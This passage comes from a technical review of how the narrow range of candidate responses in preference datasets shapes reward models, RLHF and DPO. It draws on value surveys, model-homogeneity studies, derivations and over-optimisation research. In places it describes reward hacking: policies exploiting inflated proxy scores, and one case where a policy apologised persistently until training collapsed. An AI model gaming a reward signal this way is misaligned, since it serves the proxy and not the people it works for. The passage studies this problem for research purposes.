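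A filter can also favour one kind of response over another. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored the pairs in five open datasets with a separate reward model. In four of the five, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs. They treated disagreement as a sign of poor data and used the scores, along with other signals, to build a smaller mixture that did better on standard benchmarks. Many of the discarded preferences were probably mistakes. But if an annotator preferred the religious reply and the reward model had learned mainly from people who preferred secular ones, the filter would count a sincere preference as an error. Benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge would probably not reveal the loss.

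Developers can lose further responses by keeping only the best- and worst-scored candidates. For example, four replies to the grieving user might score 9, 8, 7 and 2. The developer would keep only one of the six possible comparisons, the one between 9 and 2. If the religious reply and the one that asks about faith scored 8 and 7, neither would appear in the training data, even though annotators liked both.

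Asking for a single favourite has a milder effect. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on sets of four responses, they paired the favourite with each of the other three. All four stayed in the data, but three appeared only as rejected, however good they were. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts wrote most of the accepted responses, and 95.8% of the 2,243 prompts have exactly one accepted response. Many of those prompts may well have another acceptable answer that the dataset doesn't record as acceptable.

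Dropping ties can also discard direct evidence that a prompt has more than one kind of acceptable response. A tie may mean that two responses are equally bad, but it may also mean that an annotator liked two quite different responses equally. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* left out tied pairs when comparing two ways of labelling the data, which makes sense for that purpose because a tie doesn't show which response to train towards. If developers do the same when building a dataset, they will tend to keep prompts with a clear winner.

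### What people chose and what models wrote

The most detailed evidence of a gap comes from a survey by Zhang and colleagues. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each country's sample was representative by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom", and chose a favourite from four responses to each prompt.

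The researchers designed the responses to 70% of the prompts around two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (such as religion, family ties and respect for authority) to secular-rational values (such as reason and individual choice). The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values (such as autonomy and tolerance). The remaining prompts concerned individualism or gender roles.

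For each prompt, Llama 3.3 70B generated answers from different perspectives. The researchers picked three by hand, one for each end of the dimension and one balanced between them. The fourth option was the model's default answer.

A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. The scores centred on about 0.5 in all five countries, with many people on either side. Scores varied mainly within countries rather than between them.

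The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o judged each answer against the balanced response that participants had seen, so that the models' scores were on the same scale. In English, nearly all the models scored towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

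From these scores, Zhang and colleagues calculated that the English outputs matched 41% of human preference scores. They counted a person as matched if, on each of the two dimensions, the person scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model. The other 59% of people were therefore more traditional or more survival-oriented, on average, than every model tested.

This method favors the models in one respect, because it counts a person who is more secular than all of them as a match. A single outlier model could also raise the percentage by lowering a minimum.

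A bigger concern is that each person's score rests on few choices. A participant would see about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or roughly seven on each if they were equally common. The main analysis left out every choice of the default response, which participants in the United States chose 61% of the time. That leaves an average American with about three choices per dimension, and scores based on three choices vary a lot by chance. If everyone had picked at random among the three hand-chosen responses, about 40% of people would have scored at least 0.5 on both dimensions, and 14% would have scored above 0.5 on both. So the 41% is not a good estimate of how many people hold particular values. The average is more reliable, and scores centred on 0.5 suggest that participants chose the two ends about equally often.

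Leaving out the default response also affects what the 41% means. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because it usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, so including it gave participants two options at one end. But participants chose it 53% of the time in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected by chance, so many people evidently liked the model's usual style. When the researchers included these choices, the scores shifted towards self-expression, although a substantial minority still preferred survival-oriented responses and the scores on the traditional dimension stayed balanced.

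The survey also asked people which response they preferred, and someone who prefers a traditional response may still find a secular one acceptable. The 59% figure therefore doesn't show that the models fail to give that share of people an acceptable response.

The researchers also checked how often a set of four temperature-sampled responses included at least one of each type, which bears more directly on preference datasets. On average across the models, 15% of sets included a traditional response and 30% included a survival-oriented one. (Elsewhere the paper gives the share of sets without such a response as 60–80%, but these averages imply 85% and 70%.) For the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's replies began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

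If every response were equally likely to be traditional, finding at least one in 15% of four-response sets would imply that about 4% of responses are traditional. A dataset builder would then need to sample 57 responses for a 90% chance of including one. The true number is probably higher for many prompts, because traditional responses are likely to be concentrated on a few prompts. Raising the temperature does not reliably fix this, since the researchers found that coverage did not rise steadily with temperature.

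These figures depend on the GPT-4o judge, which agreed with the hand labels 80–84% of the time on the traditional dimension and 88–91% on the survival dimension. Its errors probably don't explain the gap. If it missed a fifth of the traditional responses, the true rate would be 5% instead of 4%, and about 19% of sets would include one. But the researchers tested the judge on responses they had selected for being clearly distinct, and it may do worse on ordinary outputs.

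Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two dimensions cannot capture every way people's preferences differ. They chose these two because both are broad and well established, so a dataset that misses them is likely to miss subtler differences too. They also note that the study covers only five countries and languages, and advise against reading much into small differences between models. Participants also judged answers to other people's questions, and may have chosen for reasons other than values, such as clarity.

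### How similar are the answers of different models?

While the survey looked for particular values, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition of any kind. They collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots and selected 100 to test for repetition. They tested more than 70 models, and the main results cover 25 of them. Each model answered each of the 100 queries 50 times, and the researchers used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. On their scale, identical texts score 1 and responses to unrelated queries usually score between 0.1 and 0.2.

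When one model answered the same query 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 for 79% of model-query pairs. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two Alibaba models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. This matters for datasets that mix models for variety, as PRISM does.

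The models in that study date from early 2025 or before. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the within-model measurement on requests for metaphors with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The average similarity was 0.805, so the newer models' responses are still repetitive as measured by embeddings.

But they dispute what the number means. Responses to unrelated queries share no subject, so almost any two sensible answers to the same query will look similar by comparison. A better baseline would be pairs of answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs among the original models' responses by grouping the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model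 label the ideas. The median similarity was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Two candidates can therefore score above 0.8 and still give an annotator a choice between different ideas.

Some repetition remains after this correction. In *Artificial Hivemind*, pairs of responses to the same query exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. People also repeat each other, especially when they use old metaphors such as the river of time, but neither study has a human baseline for these queries. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Yang, Wenger and So did have a human baseline and still found a gap between people and models, but their task was narrower and their models were small.

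Labelling the ideas avoids having to interpret similarities, but neither labels nor embeddings show whether anyone would accept a response. When the 15 newer models each wrote 50 responses to "Write a metaphor about time", 617 of the 750 responses gave a single metaphor, and 85.1% of those used a river. If we drew four of the 617 at random, all four would use a river 52% of the time. Sets drawn from a single model would be at least as uniform on average, because models differ in how often they write about rivers. The other responses also offered less common ideas, mostly in lists of several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 ideas appeared only in such lists. When an annotator chooses a list, we can't tell which of its ideas they liked, so these rare ideas would still be hard to learn about.

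Time is an extreme example because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, but it clarifies the dispute. *Artificial Hivemind* described the metaphors as forming two main clusters, while the reanalysis found one dominant idea and many rare ones. The reanalysis is more encouraging for a dataset builder who wants a wider range, because it suggests that models can already produce the alternatives. Under either description, though, annotators would rarely see most of these alternatives with only four independent draws.

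### When a narrow range is enough

Some prompts have a single right response or a narrow range of acceptable ones, and for these a dataset loses nothing by containing similar candidates. GPT-4o classified 8,817 of the queries for *Artificial Hivemind*, about a quarter, as closed-ended. Padmakumar and colleagues found a similar share in preference datasets, though the *Artificial Hivemind* figure comes only from short English queries.

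Whether two responses count as different also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) therefore uses a separate definition of diversity for each category of prompt. If a prompt has one correct answer and nothing else matters, two responses differ only when their answers do. For a mathematics problem with several solution strategies, two responses with the same answer differ if they use different strategies.

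The reply is stronger for some datasets than others. Djuhera and colleagues classified about half of the prompts in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer as information seeking, while editing, role playing, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2–6% of the general datasets they examined. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked at conversations in which users made claims. The claims in HH-RLHF were mostly factual, while Community Alignment had relatively more about morality, relationships and users' views of themselves. A developer who trains only on factual questions may lose little from a narrow set of candidate responses, but would have few relevant examples if users later asked for advice or comfort.

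Factual prompts can also have a wide range of acceptable responses. The facts of the Battle of Hastings are fixed, but readers who ask what happened there may want a paragraph or a page, a story or a list.

For each of 60 prompts, Zhang and colleagues chose the value dimension that most clearly separated responses that seemed equally plausible. Many participants chose responses from each end of that dimension, so for these prompts, at least, both kinds of response were acceptable to many people. The frequency of such prompts in ordinary use is unknown, because the researchers selected them to represent a range of uses and not in proportion to how often people ask them.

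### Audits of the datasets themselves

The evidence so far shows that the usual way of generating candidate responses misses some acceptable ones. Finding out how much a particular dataset misses requires examining its responses. Several groups have examined responses in such datasets, but mostly to answer other questions.

The closest test of coverage used PRISM's original candidate responses. For the first turn of each conversation, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the response that best expressed one value, such as tradition, to simulate an annotator who always favoured that value. They used four methods to train two Llama models on 5,463 prompts labelled this way, then compared the trained models with the originals. Across all methods and values, the win rates for the PRISM data ranged from 49% to 65%, where 50% means that the trained model expressed the value no more often than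 the original did.

The same methods worked much better with more varied candidates, so the PRISM responses probably caused the failure. With PRISM, the methods failed even for secular-rational values, which the models already tend to express. If all four candidates are equally secular, choosing the most secular one gives the training method little to learn from. This is good evidence that PRISM contains too little variation on these two dimensions. It doesn't show how many responses are missing, and the training used GPT-4o's labels instead of the participants' own choices.

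Another approach is to describe what distinguishes the responses within each pair. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) do this with sparse autoencoders, neural networks that break an embedding into a small number of interpretable features. The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure, given how its candidate responses differ, from those its annotators express. *What's In My Human Feedback?* covers seven datasets and finds that a small number of features explain most of the preferences that can be predicted.

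Earlier work with a similar method, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts, such as whether a response had several paragraphs with headers, accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. Such a short list might mean that people care about only a few things, or that the candidate responses differed in only a few ways. The preferences alone don't show which explanation is right. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) identifies a small set of preferences that applies across many topics, but it too can find only preferences that the available responses allowed annotators to express.

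None of these methods compares a dataset with acceptable responses from outside it. No one appears to have published such a comparison in 2025 or 2026 for HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PRISM or HelpSteer. Lambert lists the measurable effects of low diversity in preference data as an open question, and notes that tools for checking whether training data match a developer's stated aims are limited.

Without an audit, coverage could be better or worse than the model studies suggest. UltraFeedback might have better coverage, since its responses come from several models and its prompts are often factual. HH-RLHF might have worse, because each prompt has only two responses, both from closely related models. For open-ended prompts with four or fewer independently drawn candidates, however, complete coverage would require models to vary their answers far more than any of these studies found.

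## What does a reward model learn about responses that nobody compared?

A reward model scores every response, including kinds of responses that no annotator saw. The comparisons may do little to determine these scores, which can depend instead on the model's initial weights or on features that the unseen responses happen to share with the compared ones. RLHF then trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses, so errors in these scores can have large effects.

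### A weight that no comparison changes

Suppose a reward model uses only two features of a reply to the grieving user: its clarity, $c$, and the amount of religious comfort it offers, $f$. The score is

$$r = w_c\,c + w_f\,f,$$

and training has to find the two weights. Write $\Delta c$ and $\Delta f$ for the differences between the chosen and the rejected reply. The loss for one comparison is then $-\log \sigma(w_c\,\Delta c + w_f\,\Delta f)$, and its gradients are

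$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_c} = -(1-p)\,\Delta c, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_f} = -(1-p)\,\Delta f,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. Each weight moves in proportion to the difference in its own feature. If every candidate is secular, $\Delta f = 0$ in every pair, and the second gradient is exactly zero throughout training. A million more comparisons of the same kind would add a million zeros.

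Suppose training gives $w_c = 2$, and consider a secular and a religious reply that both have a clarity of 0.8. The secular reply scores 1.6, and the religious one (with $f = 1$) scores $1.6 + w_f$. The model predicts that the religious reply will win 73% of the time if $w_f$ is 1, and 27% of the time if $w_f$ is −1. Models with these two values have the same loss on the dataset and the same accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source, so the usual test of a reward model can't distinguish between them.

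Adding religious replies to the dataset can fix this only if they appear in the same candidate sets as secular ones, so that annotators have to choose between replies that differ in religious content. If half the candidate sets contained only religious replies and the other half only secular ones, the dataset would include both kinds, but $\Delta f$ would still be close to zero in every pair, and the comparisons would provide little useful evidence about the weight.

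Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version of this result. For a linear reward with $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$, where $\Delta\phi$ lists the feature differences in a pair. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated weights $\hat{w}$ and the true weights $w^*$ satisfy

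$$\sqrt{(\hat{w}-w^*)^\top\, \Sigma\, (\hat{w}-w^*)} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $n$. The left side counts errors only in directions in which the compared responses differed. In the grief example, the only non-zero entry of $\Sigma$ is the average of $(\Delta c)^2$. More data therefore gives an increasingly accurate $w_c$, but the inequality puts no limit on the error in $w_f$.

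If training follows the gradient alone, $w_f$ keeps its initial value. Developers often add regularisation that shrinks weights towards zero, and $w_f$ then ends near zero. This amounts to assuming that religious comfort makes no difference to anyone.

Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism, which lowers the score of a response according to how poorly the data cover it. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which always picking the highest-scoring one falls short of the best choice by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. With pessimism, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Pessimism protects users from responses that the reward model overrates, but it would also heavily penalize a religious reply merely because nobody had compared one. The guarantee is also only useful if the data cover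 the responses that the best policy would write.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, so its weights rarely start at zero. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the original model's tendencies remain. They gave prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. The Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than the Llama-based models did, and words about individual goals, such as "success", lower. The language models already differed in the same way before anyone turned them into reward models.

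To hold the data constant, the researchers trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma on identical preferences. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Runs of different sizes suggested that mitigating the difference takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. The gap was also large between two publicly available models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities.

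These results fit the two-feature derivation but don't test it directly. Christian and colleagues varied the source and amount of data, but not how often the compared responses differed in these values. One-word answers are also unlike most replies a reward model has to score. Still, the comparisons didn't fully determine the scores, since two models trained on the same comparisons ended up with different ones.

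### When the wrong feature gets the credit

A feature can also appear in the comparisons but always together with another. Suppose the dataset includes religious replies, but the model that wrote them always made them long. Every pair that differs in religious content then compares a long religious reply with a short secular one. Suppose too that annotators choose the religious reply 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2, and do so entirely because of the religious comfort.

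Let $w_\ell$ be the weight on length, and let both features differ by one unit in each pair. The loss then depends only on the sum $w_f + w_\ell$. The correct weights, 2 for religious comfort and 0 for length, fit the data perfectly, but so do 0 and 2, or 5 and −3. The two weights have equal gradients, so training them from zero ends with both at 1. The resulting model overrates long secular replies and underrates short religious ones.

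How training divides credit between the features depends on details unrelated to what people want. If length differs by three units in each pair instead of one, the gradient for its weight is three times as large, and training from zero ends with $w_f = 0.2$ and $w_\ell = 0.6$. Religious comfort then contributes 0.2 to the score difference and length contributes $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, so length gets 90% of the credit. Conspicuous features such as length and formatting may have a similar advantage in real reward models, though the units of a neural network's features are harder to compare.

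The dataset contains both religious and secular replies, and annotators have compared them, but some combinations of length and viewpoint are missing, such as a short religious reply or a long secular one. This gap is harder to notice than a missing kind of response because both kinds are present.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model learned to score responses containing apologies highly. The policy then apologised persistently, and training collapsed. Apologies may have accompanied something that the preference labels did reward, such as admitting a mistake, but this is a guess.

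### Testing one feature at a time

To find out which features a reward model favours, researchers need pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, and ordinary datasets contain few of them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for five features, using 100 queries for each: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote a response to each query, and a language model rewrote it to strengthen the feature. Rewriting tends to change other things too, so the researchers had the altered response rewritten again without the added feature. They then compared the two rewrites, which both carry the side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

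The researchers tested four reward models trained on the open Skywork preference dataset and three general language models used as judges. The models favoured the more structured response in 89.5% of pairs and the longer one in 60.1%. Across all five features, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations.

The reward models agreed with people best on structure, even though the 89.5% figure looks like the worst result. They conflicted with the majority in only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the lists too. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they conflicted with the majority more than half the time. Some conflict is unavoidable because a majority of three is a noisy measure, but noise alone would not push the conflict rate above half.

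In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response had it. Jargon in ordinary responses may come with expertise. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the jargon, people were less favourable to it than the training data implied. Averaged over the five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices on the altered pairs and at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. We would expect this if reward models credit a feature with the value of whatever usually accompanies it, though the correlations don't prove that this is the cause.

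The researchers then tried to correct the models with extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and recorded the original winner as preferred. They trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. The average rate of conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

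| Feature | Change in conflict with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | Down 22.8 points |
| Jargon | Down 17.1 points |
| Length | Down 3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Up 3.8 points, from 40.6% to 44.4% |
| Structure | Up 4.7 points, from 12.6% to 17.3% |

Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have noticed neither the problem nor the improvement.

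The two increases show the risk of filling gaps in a dataset with pairs that no annotator has judged. In every added pair, the response with the feature was labelled the loser. That works for jargon, which people tended to dislike, but it overcorrects for lists, which people liked. If a developer added religious replies to a dataset and labelled them all as losers, or all as winners, the reward model would learn the developer's assumption.

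Another weakness of the design is that the altered response was made from one that had already lost, so a reward model can often predict the result without changing the weight it gives the added feature. In the gradient formula, $1-p$ is then small, and training barely changes that weight. A pair that differed only in the feature, with a person choosing the winner, would be more informative.

### What optimisation does with the errors

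RLHF turns errors in the scores into changes in behaviour. In the usual formulation, training maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the *reference model*, the model from which training started. If $\hat{r}$ is the learned score and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, the policy that achieves the maximum is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat{r}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

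Suppose the reference model writes religious replies to the grief prompt 2% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.5, and religious and secular replies are equally good. If the untrained weight $w_f$ happens to be 2, the odds of a religious reply rise by a factor of $e^4 \approx 55$, and the policy writes one 53% of the time. If the weight is −2, the policy writes one about once in 2,700 replies. The preference data are identical in both cases. With the negative weight, later candidate sets drawn from the policy would almost never include a religious reply, so further rounds of comparison would probably not correct the error.

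Optimisation also favours responses whose scores are too high. Suppose there are 100 kinds of response outside the data, all equally good. If the reward model's errors for them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring kind will be overrated by about 2.5 on average. A strongly optimised policy will concentrate on that kind, even though the reward model does not overrate the 100 kinds on average.

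Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on models from 2022. They replaced human annotators with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model, trained a proxy reward model on its labels, and then optimised policies against the proxy. They could then use the gold model to track how good the outputs were by the standard that had produced the labels. The gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and then declined. This pattern is now called over-optimisation.

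Gao and colleagues found that the exact form of the curve depended on whether they used reinforcement learning or generated several responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, but the relationship between the proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence as those of smaller policies. In these experiments, penalising divergence during reinforcement learning could stop a policy from diverging too far, but it did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence.

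Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, but not the kinds of response compared. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model. It also notes that researchers in this area often take the reward model as given and don't ask how far a particular preference dataset allows a policy to move.

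Newer evidence about coverage is mostly indirect. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) ran several rounds of training and compared a fixed dataset with one whose responses improved between rounds. The fixed dataset led to a lower win rate on prompts unlike those in training. However, the new responses were meant to be better as well as different, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coverage from that of quality.

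*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compared groups of eight over-optimised responses with groups of eight normal ones. The model's internal representations were more similar within each type than between types. This suggests that over-optimised responses occupy a distinct region of the representation space, but it is not evidence that the preference data lacked examples from that region.

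The PRISM experiment by Zhang and colleagues is still the closest to a direct test, but it measured whether a policy could learn to express a value, not whether the policy over-optimised the reward model. A direct test would keep the dataset's size and quality constant, remove one acceptable kind of response, and measure how soon the true quality of the policy's outputs begins to fall.

### How much coverage does training need?

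Without such an experiment, theory gives some guidance. According to Song and colleagues' result, described earlier, direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs data that covers every policy (global coverage), while RLHF needs data that covers only policies close to the reference model (local coverage). They call DPO *offline* because it uses only stored pairs, and RLHF *online* because the policy generates new responses during training. The reward model scores these new responses, but no person judges them.

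The results rest on four main assumptions:

- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a single true reward $r^*$ of limited size.
- The responses in the dataset come from the reference model.
- The learned scores are accurate on average for the reference model's responses, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$.
- For RLHF, no learned score is larger than $R'$ or smaller than $-R'$. Developers often ensure this by clipping or normalising the scores.

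Song and colleagues then judge a policy by its average true reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model.

DPO treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score of a response, up to a constant for each prompt. To show how this can fail, Song and colleagues consider a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model produces only A and B. Suppose the best policy would produce A 70% of the time and B 30%, and that DPO's scores for both are too low by 0.1, a small error that the assumptions allow. If $\beta$ is 1, both probabilities shrink by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$, to about 63% and 27%, and the remaining 10% goes to C. If $\beta$ were 0.1, the same error would give C a probability of about 63%.

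The DPO loss does not prevent this, because it depends only on the difference between the scores of A and B, which has not changed. C could be excellent or abusive without affecting the loss. Since the reference model never writes C, the KL divergence is infinite, and the policy is infinitely bad by the researchers' criterion.

For RLHF, the proof starts from the fact that the policy could simply have stayed at the reference model, where the divergence is zero. The trained policy must do at least as well as that by the learned scores:

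$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat{r}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat{r}] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

The second inequality holds because two average scores between $-R'$ and $R'$ can differ by at most $2R'$. So the policy stays within a known distance of the reference model. It can fall short of the best policy only if the reward model scores the best policy's responses too low or this policy's responses too high. If neither policy produces any response more than $C$ times as often as the reference model does, the shortfall is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

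This guarantee can be weak in practice. If scores lie between −2 and 2 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the limit on the divergence is 8 nats. A policy within that limit could produce only one kind of response, which the reference model produces once in every 3,000 responses. $C$ could then be about 3,000, and even a small average error might allow a large shortfall. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be finite but very large.

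The theorem also doesn't help with responses that the reference model never generates. Any policy that generates them has infinite divergence from the reference model, so the "best" policy in the theorem doesn't generate them either.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) had been more pessimistic in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They argued that existing methods, with or without a separate reward model, need uniform coverage of all prompts and responses. This is extremely hard to achieve because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Song and colleagues' result shows that RLHF can work with less coverage if the scores are bounded and the policy stays near the reference model. Both groups conclude that DPO needs the broader coverage.

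Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid method that adds a KL divergence penalty to DPO. The penalty is measured on new responses from the policy, but the method uses no new preferences. On a summarisation task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the hybrid raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the divergence from 69 to 49. This supports the theory, since the hybrid differs from DPO only in its control over divergence. The hybrid still did worse than full RLHF, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better to new responses.

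### Can a pretrained model fill the gap?

We have good reason to expect some generalisation. A language model was probably trained on many condolence letters, both religious and secular, so a reward model built from it can tell them apart. The preference data may also contain relevant evidence from other prompts. For example, if annotators compared wedding toasts with and without a blessing, $\Delta f$ would not be zero for those pairs, and training would change $w_f$ even if every reply about grief were secular.

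Song and colleagues showed this with simulated data. They described each of 100 responses by 16 numbers and generated 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of them. The best response was not one of the 50, yet both RLHF and DPO made it more likely. This was possible because the 50 responses together covered all 16 dimensions and the true reward was a linear function of those numbers.

In a second simulation, the researchers removed the shared features, so that a comparison between two responses gave no information about any other response. The data covered half of the 500 responses. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, even though their true rewards were random and many were poor. A reward model can therefore score an unseen response accurately only if the features that determine its value varied among the compared responses.

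The evidence from real reward models is mixed. One-word answers are probably rare in preference datasets, yet training on ordinary comparisons brought the Llama-based and Gemma-based models' scores for them closer together, so some information must have carried over. But a gap often remained, and two models' scores can match each other without matching people's preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the reward models handled isolated changes in structure well but changes in jargon and vagueness badly, although all three features occur in ordinary responses.

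The linear derivation also simplifies how neural networks learn by assuming fixed features, as Zhu and colleagues do in their theory. Training normally changes a network's features as well as its final weights, so the score of a religious reply can change even if every comparison is between secular ones. The change might be in the right direction, but nothing in the data would correct it if it weren't.

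Generalising from other prompts is also difficult because the value of a feature can depend on the situation. A blessing may be welcome in a toast at a religious wedding but presumptuous in a reply to a stranger. A reward model that learned about religious language only from weddings could overrate it for the grieving user, and one that learned only from office emails could underrate it. To score the reply well, the model needs evidence about how religious language and the situation interact, which probably requires comparisons from similar situations.

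Developers can check for some of these gaps before they train a policy. For any two responses, Zhu and colleagues use the quantity

$$\sqrt{\Delta\phi^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\phi},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive number and $I$ is the identity matrix. It is large when few of the compared pairs differed in the same way, and computing it takes no new judgments. In the two-feature example, suppose the average of $(\Delta c)^2$ is 0.24 and $\lambda$ is 0.01. A pair that differs by one unit in clarity gets a value of 2, while a pair that differs by one unit in religious comfort gets 10. Zhu and colleagues suggest that annotators should compare the pairs with the highest values first. But the calculation only works for responses that already exist, so someone would first have to write the religious reply or get a model to write it.

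## Can the choice of candidates change the scores of responses that were compared?

The choice of candidates can change these scores if people disagree about the responses. Even if annotators compare two responses thousands of times, the gap between the two scores may depend on which other responses are in the dataset. The mix of candidates makes no difference if one Bradley–Terry model describes everyone's preferences, the reward model is flexible enough to represent the true scores, and comparisons are plentiful. Otherwise, adding a missing kind of response may also change how the reward model ranks the responses that were already there.

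### When the mix makes no difference

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one response beats another are $e$ raised to the difference between their scores, so the odds multiply. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1. When real preferences follow this rule, the true scores give the correct odds for every pair, so no other scores can fit better, whichever pairs are common in the dataset.

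The rule usually fails when groups have different tastes. Take three replies to the grieving user: A offers secular comfort, B asks whether faith helps and follows the user's lead, and C offers religious comfort. Suppose people rank them as follows (the percentages are invented).

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 15% | B | A | C |
| 25% | B | C | A |
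| 20% | C | A | B |

The last group wants religious comfort and finds the question about faith intrusive. The rows add up to 60% of people preferring A to B, 80% preferring B to C, and 55% preferring A to C. The first two figures correspond to odds of 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. The true figure is 55%, so no set of scores can match all three percentages.

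Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Theorem 2) that if the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model is wrong about even one pair, some other mix of the same responses leads to different scores.

To see why, let $\pi$ be the mix, meaning the distribution from which the dataset's candidates come, and let $P(y \succ y')$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The gradient of the loss with respect to a response's score is proportional to the gap between its actual and predicted win rates. With unlimited data, training therefore settles where

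$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big]$$

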